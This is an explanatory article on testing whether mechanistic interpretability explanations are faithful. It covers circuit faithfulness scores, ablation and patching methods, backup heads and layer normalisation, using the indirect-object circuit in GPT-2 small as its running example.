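# Testing whether a mechanistic explanation is faithful: off-distribution activations, layer normalisation and backup circuits

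## What a faithful explanation is, and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A network learns its procedures through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. A researcher can inspect every weight without knowing what they do together. A mechanistic explanation names the internal parts that produce some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and describes what each part contributes. Researchers test such explanations mostly by experiment, changing something inside the network while it runs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

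### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of a running sum at that token's position, and every later part of the model adds its output to the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

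Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each token so far a weight (it "attends" to the tokens with high weights), reads information from their residual streams and writes it into the stream at the current position. MLP layers, which are blocks of simple artificial neurons, work on one position at a time. An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes on a given input. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its size before each layer reads it, and again before the unembedding.

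### Removing a part, or swapping its output

Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its output on an unrelated input. The replacement is meant to carry no relevant information. If the behaviour gets worse, the component mattered, but judging how much it mattered requires knowing what else may have responded to the change.

In an invented model, the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a competing wrong answer, is 3.5. Head A contributes 2.0, a later head B contributes 1.0, and everything else contributes 0.5. If a researcher ablates A and holds the outputs of B and the rest fixed, the logit difference drops by 2.0 to 1.5. This drop is A's direct effect, the contribution that reaches the scores through the residual stream without passing through later components. In a real run, however, B recomputes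 its output from a changed input. A's total effect is the whole change in the logit difference once everything after A has responded. If B had only been amplifying A's signal, its contribution might shrink to 0.2, which would leave a logit difference of 0.7 and make A's total effect 2.8. If B's contribution instead grows to 2.2 when A's signal is absent, the logit difference is 2.7 and A's total effect is only 0.8, although its direct effect is still 2.0.

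The direct effect can be calculated without ablating anything. The final residual stream is the sum of the component outputs c₁, c₂, …. With the layer normalisation divisor held at its ordinary value, the logit of the right answer is the sum of the terms w · cᵢ plus a constant, where w is the direction the unembedding uses to compute that logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the direct effect of component i as the term w · cᵢ. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual prompts, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the component's own term and may also break whatever depended on the component.

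Activation patching is more targeted. It replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different, deliberately chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace the output of one MLP layer with the saved value, and measure how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", repeating this for each of the other layers. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds only components whose output depends on the landmark. A component that registers that the sentence is about a location has the same output on both prompts, so patching will miss it however important it is.

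Patching can run in either direction. Noising starts from a clean run, in which the model shows the behaviour, and replaces an activation with one from a corrupted prompt; if performance drops, the clean activation was necessary. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores a clean activation; if the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient. The two methods can pick out different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small logic circuits. In the first, component C produces the answer only when it receives signals from both A and B. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, but only denoising C restores it, because denoising A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. In the second, C needs only one of the two signals. Denoising either A or B restores the answer, but noising A alone does no damage because B is still clean. Redundant attention heads in real models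 resemble this OR circuit, so a researcher who noises one component at a time will overlook them.

In denoising, a clean activation from a late layer already carries the results of all the clean computation before it. It can therefore restore the behaviour on its own, so the restoration doesn't show whether the earlier components mattered.

### The indirect object task and its circuit

An example used throughout this literature comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates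 with random names. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They made corrupted prompts by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name stands out as the answer.

A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, carry out this procedure. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections, like this one, together with the claim that it produces the behaviour.

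| Group of heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token right after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position, a signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Provide the same signal by another route: at the second "John", attend to the token after the first, where the previous token heads have written |
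| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the last token, read the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Name movers | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output |
| Negative name movers | Act like name movers with the sign reversed, lowering the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Do little of the copying in the intact model, but take it over when the name movers are missing |

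Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the logits with path patching, which lets a changed activation reach only chosen destinations. They corrupted the direct route from each head to the output and identified three name movers, which raise the logit difference, and two negative name movers, which lower it. It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer, but Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

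The evidence is stronger for some roles than for others. Wang and colleagues separately tested whether the name movers copy names, by passing the internal representation of a name through each head's weights and checking whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This happened in more than 95% of cases, compared with fewer than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate token and induction heads, they list checks they did not have time to make. Their explanation also does not cover the MLP layers, which they left running throughout, although the model cannot do the task when all MLP layers after the first are removed.

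To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average on the corrupted sentences. The logit difference was about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's. They also ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to find the eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from separate runs on GPT-2 small, where ablating the three name movers changed the margin by 0.28 from 2.57. From this experiment alone, the heads that write the answer would hardly seem to matter.

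### Two meanings of faithfulness

The 87% is a faithfulness score, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In a stricter sense, often called mechanistic faithfulness, an explanation must describe the computation that the model performs as well as match its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their steps also match. They define explanatory faithfulness over a set of inputs by how closely the explanation's predicted intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, keep the distinction and regard the stricter property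 as the protection against "just-so stories".

A high score does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, because different procedures can compute the same thing. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which reach the same ordered list by different steps. He adds that if two of them had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. This is a good reason to compare intermediate states as well as final answers.

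Even a tiny network can have many explanations that fit its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran every possible subnetwork on its own. Eighty-five reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each allowed on average about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. Language models are very different from this network, and the number of readings fell when the researchers trained one network on several functions at once, so a network that performs more functions may allow fewer readings. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone does not seem to remove the problem.

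Méloux and colleagues concede that an explanation may not need to be unique. If it predicts what a model will do and lets people control it, perhaps it does not matter that other explanations would do so equally well. This seems right for someone who uses only the inputs and interventions of the original test, but much less so for anyone who wants to go beyond them.

An explanation can also score well while omitting part of the model's mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one would get a perfect score but miss half the mechanism. Similarly, in their experiments, a reduced IOI circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the complete 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46.

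A circuit can match the model well on average and still differ from it on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked at worst cases instead of means and found sentences from the original IOI task, some with romantic settings, on which the circuit's output was far from the model's. Conversely, a circuit can match the model on a single sentence while computing a vastly different function, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out.

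### How the tests mislead, and what an error costs

Comparing intermediate states on ordinary inputs would partly test mechanistic faithfulness, but Gauderis and colleagues note that a causal claim needs data from interventions, and interventions disturb the network. Three disturbances can make a wrong explanation pass or a right one fail. First, a replaced activation can put the network into an internal state that ordinary inputs do not produce, so that the output changes through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) traces this effect to patches that combine two unrelated directions. Second, removing a component can shrink the residual stream. Layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that is left, even if no other component has changed its output. Third, later components may compensate for the removed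 one, as the backup name movers do, so that an important component looks dispensable.

Such cases also arise outside hand-built examples. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-size circuits from four automatic discovery methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. They attribute part of this to ablation, which changes the inputs that the retained components receive.

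The harm an untested explanation can do depends on how it is used. One use is to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned from their circuit that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes if the indirect object's name, like the subject's, appeared twice. When an added sentence repeated the indirect object's name, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead. They acknowledge that such examples could have been found without the circuit. An explanation that describes the wrong mechanism can't be relied on for such predictions because, as Olah warns, a different mechanism may behave differently outside the data on which it matched the model. It would give a safety reviewer good reason for confidence only on the tested inputs.

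Explanations are also used to repair models, where even a reasonable localisation method can mislead. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact they applied causal tracing, a kind of denoising that shows at which layers a clean activation restores the right answer. They then edited the weights at various layers to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Always editing the same early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

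## Scoring a circuit, and how the choices change the score

The IOI circuit's 87% score comes from two average logit differences, F(M) for the full model M and F(C) for the circuit C with every head outside it ablated. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which is 0.46, or 13% of F(M). Subtracting that 13% from 100% gives the 87%.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

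This percentage takes zero as the score of a model with nothing left intact, but such a model can score well above or below zero. Later papers often correct for this by subtracting the score of the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use this version:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

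Here m is the performance measure, usually the logit difference, and ∅ is the empty circuit. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.0. A researcher first replaces removed activations with averages. The empty circuit then scores 0.2 and the circuit 2.6, so faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2), or 86%. The researcher then resamples instead, using activations from a prompt on which the competing answer is correct. These favour the wrong answer, so the empty circuit scores −1.0 and the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness falls to (1.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0), or 55%, because the circuit now has to outweigh evidence for the wrong answer as well as work without the rest of the model. Without subtracting the empty circuit's score, the two results would have been 87% and 40%.

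Wang and colleagues add a criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit C to respond to further ablations as the full model M does. For every set K of heads in C, the incompleteness score |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "with K ablated too". This test can show that a researcher has found only one of two identical circuits. If K contains every head in C, ablating it leaves nothing of C, but the full model still answers correctly using the other circuit, so the score is large.

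The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. When they removed random sets or whole groups of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two logit differences stayed close. They then used a greedy search, adding one head at a time to the removed set K to widen the gap. This found sets with an incompleteness score of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no clear interpretation. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion, which covers every subset. The reduced circuit without backup and negative name movers did worse on random sets and groups, but about equally badly under the greedy search.

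Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each head v, there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. K is removed first because redundant heads can hide one another's effects. For most heads, Wang and colleagues could use the rest of the head's group as K. With the chosen sets, removing any head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This standard is lenient because the researcher may choose whichever K makes the head matter.

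Some later papers use "completeness" for a simpler measurement, the score that remains after ablating the circuit itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reverses the scale with a "kill" score, which reaches 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything. If ablating the circuit with averages leaves the invented model with a logit difference of 0.9, the kill score is (3.0 − 0.9) / (3.0 − 0.2), or 75%. A circuit can have high faithfulness but a low kill score, since it may be able to do the task alone while the intact model hardly depends on it.

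### One circuit under many ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They then varied the procedure and rescored the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, measuring the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

Miller and colleagues began with the difference between nodes and edges. A node is a component, such as a head, and an edge is the connection through which one component reads another's output. Wang and colleagues had traced the circuit edge by edge but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test leaves every connection among the circuit's own heads in place, including those that have no role in the explanation. Ablating edges cuts these connections too. This raised the score substantially, even though it removes more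 of the model, presumably because some of the connections had been lowering the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues also restricted the circuit's edges to the token positions in the explanation, the median score was well over 100%. They find this concerning because this version of the test best represents the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, and a score below 0% means that it favours the wrong one.

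Resampled values from the three-name sentences gave lower scores than averages over such sentences, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges. The score also rose steadily as more sentences were included in the average, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. Both results probably occur because an average over few sentences still contains traces of their particular names, and a resampled value is in effect an average over one sentence.

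The way a test treats token positions affects how much of each head's output it keeps. The IOI explanation gives each head a role at particular positions, such as the second "John", and the original test kept the head's output only there. When Miller and colleagues stopped distinguishing between positions, the score fell. The opposite happened with the circuit that a four-layer attention-only model uses to fill in variable names in Python documentation. That circuit scored poorly when restricted to its stated positions, which suggests that it does important work at other positions.

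The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score on the IOI sentences than Wang and colleagues' method of dividing the averages. The score was also higher for sentences that mention the subject first than for those that begin with the indirect object.

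Some single prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes these extremes largely to the scoring ratio, which becomes very large when the full model hardly prefers either answer. Its measurements show that the worst scores tend to occur where the model's own behaviour is weak, so they need not indicate a defective circuit. This explanation accounts less easily for the spread among ordinary prompts. In Miller and colleagues' tests, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few extreme values cannot produce.

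Scores for a circuit in Pythia-2.8B show why the empty circuit matters. The task is to name an athlete's sport out of three. In the empty circuit, with every component replaced by its average, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. With values resampled from another prompt, it was never right, because that prompt always named a player of a different sport. The circuit itself also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues add that its discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to find a full circuit.

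### What the task requires

Miller and colleagues tested whether some of these procedures are simply wrong and the right one would reveal the true circuit. They used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program, so the true mechanism was known. One program reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. A connection from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each character. Setting it to zero breaks the program, but resampling it from another prompt does no harm, because positions are the same in every prompt.

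Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this program to compare three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. They counted the connection as part of the true circuit because zeroing it does damage, but the algorithms used resampled values or approximations to them, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling instead and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

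They conclude that the researcher must fix the ablation and the measure, as well as the prompts, before there is a best circuit to find. In the IOI task, replacing activations with their averages over sentences from the same template preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Replacing them with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model output a name at all. A low score under zero ablation and a high one under mean ablation can both be correct, because they measure performance on different tasks.

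The explanation being tested settles some of these choices. Miller and colleagues hold that a researcher who specifies a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges, and that the same goes for token positions. These are the choices under which the IOI circuit overshoots.

### How far to trust the number

A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Two belong to compiled models. The others are the IOI circuit, the Python documentation circuit, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model, and a greater-than circuit that helps GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

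Their strictest tests set an ideal standard:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the reverse, within ten percentage points of half the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** each edge should matter clearly more than an edge on a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

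| Circuit | How often it outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main results, fail in the appendix |

A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test detected no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one. The failures on minimality are more informative. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters, since they tested heads instead of edges and could first remove a head's substitutes.

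Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their scores are very unlikely to be due to chance. Random circuits of equal size are much easier to outperform. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that each of its 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random edge sets of the same size.

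Scores for removing a circuit can also mislead. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

A different sample of prompts may change the circuit as well as its score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automatic circuit discovery on 100 resampled datasets per task, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. Wording can matter even more. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, GPT-2 small's circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups, depending on the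 sentence template, and the groups had almost no edges in common. A good average score over mixed templates may therefore not describe any single mechanism.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) quantifies the uncertainty in a fixed circuit's score. It treats the score as an average over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions, with each result between 0 and 1. After n runs, a standard bound places the true average within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the observed one with probability 1 − δ. For 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.030. The bound holds only if the researcher chose the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the score looks good tends to overstate it.

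Asiaee avoids this with intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version spreads the 5% risk of error over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 2,000 runs to 0.070. Another version uses the small variation among the actual results to narrow the margin to about 0.005. A researcher who picks the best of many circuits needs a further correction, because the highest score is partly luck.

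The method gave average recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972 on five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. For the three name movers alone, 110 runs were enough to establish a recovery of at least 0.90. These scores are not directly comparable with the 87% of the 26-head circuit, because Asiaee used denoising, and the name movers' clean outputs already contain the result of the earlier steps. Asiaee also capped scores at 1, which hides any overshoot. The interval is narrow, but a very partial explanation can pass this test. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate and cannot guarantee that the measure captures the mechanism.

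The strength of the intervention can affect the score far more than sampling error does. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped internal values between images and checked whether a compressed version of the network gave the same answer. Among the versions that kept half the units of one layer, the best agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

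### How the benchmark scores circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark removes some of this freedom by fixing the procedure. Each prompt comes with one counterfactual prompt, which supplies all the replacement values. The measure m is the logit of the prompt's correct answer minus that of the counterfactual's correct answer. Mueller and colleagues stress that the pairing largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to give the right name a higher logit than a random name.

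The benchmark ranks discovery methods instead of single circuits. A method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and a fraction of its neurons as the same fraction of those edges. Plotting faithfulness f against size k gives a curve, from which the benchmark calculates two scores:

- **Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR)** = ∫ f dk, the area under the curve. Higher is better.
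- **Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD)** = ∫ |1 − f| dk, the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

If f is 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 1.0 over the rest, the performance ratio is 1.2 and the distance is 0.2. If f is 0.6 instead of 1.4, the ratio drops to 0.8 but the distance is still 0.2. Leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, therefore improves a circuit's ratio but worsens its distance, so the distance is the better guide for anyone who wants to explain the model.

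*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a combination of four discovery methods that achieved a ratio of 2.43 and a distance of 0.03 on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The two figures must describe different circuits, because an area of 2.43 under the curve implies a distance of at least 1.43 from a perfect match. On the same task, random circuits had a distance of 0.75. A fast approximation to activation patching reached a distance of 0.03 when it searched with counterfactual values, but 0.29 when it searched with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected such a gap, because the benchmark also tests with counterfactual values.

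### What a report of a score must state

A reader can interpret a faithfulness score only with the details of the test. For the IOI circuit's 87%, they are:

| Detail | The IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Model and prompts | GPT-2 small, sentences from 15 templates |
| Measure | Logit of the indirect object minus logit of the subject |
| Parts left running | 26 heads at their stated token positions, and all MLP layers |
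| Parts ablated | Whole heads outside the circuit, and the circuit's heads at other positions |
| Replacement values | Averages over sentences with three unrelated names, about seven per template |
| Calculation | Ratio of averages, without subtracting the empty circuit |
| Scores before division | 3.56 for the full model, about 3.1 for the circuit |

The report should give the raw scores, including the empty circuit's, so that others can recalculate the percentage. It should also give the spread across prompts, which Miller and colleagues found missing from the IOI explanation, and a comparison with random circuits of stated sizes. If it gives a confidence interval, it should also say whether the researcher fixed the number of runs beforehand and how many candidate circuits they compared. Testing a second kind of ablation is worth the extra runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) first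 replaces activations with zeros, then repeats its main experiments with averages. If the two results differ, the researcher should say which task the circuit is supposed to perform.

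## Choosing the value that replaces a removed activation

The same circuit can score differently depending on whether removed activations are replaced with zeros, averages or resampled values, partly because each choice gives the circuit a different task and disturbs the rest of the network differently. Any of these replacements can create an internal state that the model never produces on ordinary inputs, and some of the damage then comes from the replacement value rather than from losing the component.

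### How a replacement creates an unnatural state

Suppose two activations are always either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If a researcher patches the second activation from a (−1, −1) run into a (1, 1) run, the result is (1, −1). The model produces both values, but never together. Replacing both activations with their averages gives (0, 0), which the model never produces either. A later neuron that responds to the difference between the two activations would be inactive on every ordinary input but active at (1, −1), so the patch could change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

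The same problem arises for real activations, which are spread out instead of sitting on two points. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, consider natural states that fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first point's first coordinate with the second point's second coordinate gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. They prove that some coordinate swaps leave the natural region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

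Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that one can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to a single neuron produces a combination that would practically never occur naturally. They divide the damage from an ablation into two parts rather than trying to rule out such states. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the effect of misleading information in the replacement value. That value may belong to a different input, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were that input. It may also conflict with the remaining activations, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

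In their example, a model relies on a single component to tell two equally common inputs apart, and it gives the right label a probability of 99%. Without the component's information, it should give each label 50%. The KL divergence between these two predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is 0.64. Resampling the component from a random input leaves its value unchanged half the time. The other half, it inserts the value for the wrong input, so the model gives the wrong label 99% and the divergence is 4.50. The average divergence is 2.25, and more than 70% of this comes from misleading information, even though every inserted value is one the component takes on a real input.

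### What each value removes and adds

| Replacement value | What it removes | What it can add by accident | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output, including anything that is the same on every input | A strong signal, if the component's output is rarely near zero | Does the behaviour need this component at all? |
| Average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies within the set | A blend that no prompt produces | Does the behaviour need the details that vary within the set? |
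| Value from a random prompt | Whatever varies within the set | The details of the other prompt | Does the behaviour survive when those details are wrong? |
| Value from a matched prompt | The detail in which the two prompts differ | The competing detail | Does this component carry that detail? |
| Gaussian noise | Some of the information, depending on the strength of the noise | Values unlike any in training | Which parts can restore the answer after this corruption? |
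| Optimised constant | Everything that varies with the input | A fixed signal that helps with the task | How well could the model do without this component's information? |

A component whose output is normally around 5 is as far from its usual state at 0 as at 10, so zero is not a neutral replacement. Zeroing also changes the size of the residual stream, and so the normalisation scale. Li and Janson note that zero would be a fair signal of missing information in a model trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training. But retraining a model with dropout would produce a different model, probably one with more redundancy, which would make it harder to explain.

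The average is the best single guess at an activation if later layers use it linearly and the researcher measures error by squared distance. In other cases it can be a poor guess. For example, suppose an activation is 1 or −1 equally often and a later layer squares it. The result is always 1, but replacing the activation with its average, 0, changes the result to 0.

A matched prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, so its activations conflict less with those that remain. But because the replacement depends on the original prompt, it can still contain useful information about that prompt. Li and Janson call such a method a partial ablation, in contrast to a total ablation, whose replacement value is independent of the input. Matched prompts also take ingenuity to write, and some behaviours may have no suitable ones.

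### Noise against matched prompts

Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the vectors of the important tokens as they enter the model, which corrupts everything computed from them. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this method with matched prompts in denoising experiments. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. For the matched prompts, they replaced the important tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

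They first looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, recalls facts. They corrupted the subject of each sentence, using either noise or matched prompts, and then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the subject's last token. With noise, the recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, while with matched prompts the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, however many layers they restored together. Restoring layers together also raised the peak. In the noise experiments, it was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. A researcher who used noise and restored several layers together would therefore have found the facts much more concentrated in particular layers than one who used matched prompts and restored single layers.

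Results on the IOI task suggest why. On 500 prompts, the name movers in GPT-2 small gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the second mention of the subject in two ways. Replacing it with the indirect object's name produces another valid IOI sentence with the opposite answer, and the name movers behaved normally, with the two names' roles swapped. When the corruption was noise instead, the name movers split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

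Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after the name swap but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise also reached the name movers by other routes, which restoring these heads could not correct. Under noise, a duplicate token head in the first layer largely lost its usual attention pattern and appeared to harm performance, although other evidence shows that it helps.

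Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and the largest model they tested had about 6 billion parameters. Noise also does not always exaggerate the peak, since matched prompts gave a sharper one than noise did on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched prompts wherever possible, and noise when no similar phrase has the same number of tokens.

The components identified using a matched prompt depend on which detail is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the subject, at most one of the three name movers stood out under any measure, but almost every method identified all three when they changed the two names earlier in the sentence.

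The choice of replacement also affects which measure will work. With three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence, the model gives the original indirect object a probability of only 0.0005. A negative name mover can hardly lower this, so a test based on probability misses the head. The logit difference has no lower limit, so it still detects the head.

### Optimising the replacement

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

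a* = arg min over a of E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output when the component's value is a, L is the loss (usually the KL divergence), and E is the average over the task's inputs. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, adjusts a, starting from the component's average value.

No total ablation can do less damage than replacing the activation with the constant a*. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant, a*. Because a* also contains no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any further damage from using zeros, averages or resampled values to spoofing.

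On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, researchers ablated each attention head and MLP layer separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as using its average. The researchers reasoned that at least two thirds of the damage from these three methods came from misleading information. Optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as using values from matched prompts with other names. Its ranking of the components was also the closest to the one from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for averages and 0.590 for zeros. These results support the preference for matched prompts, and suggest that zeros can distort the ranking of components as well as the estimated importance of each one.

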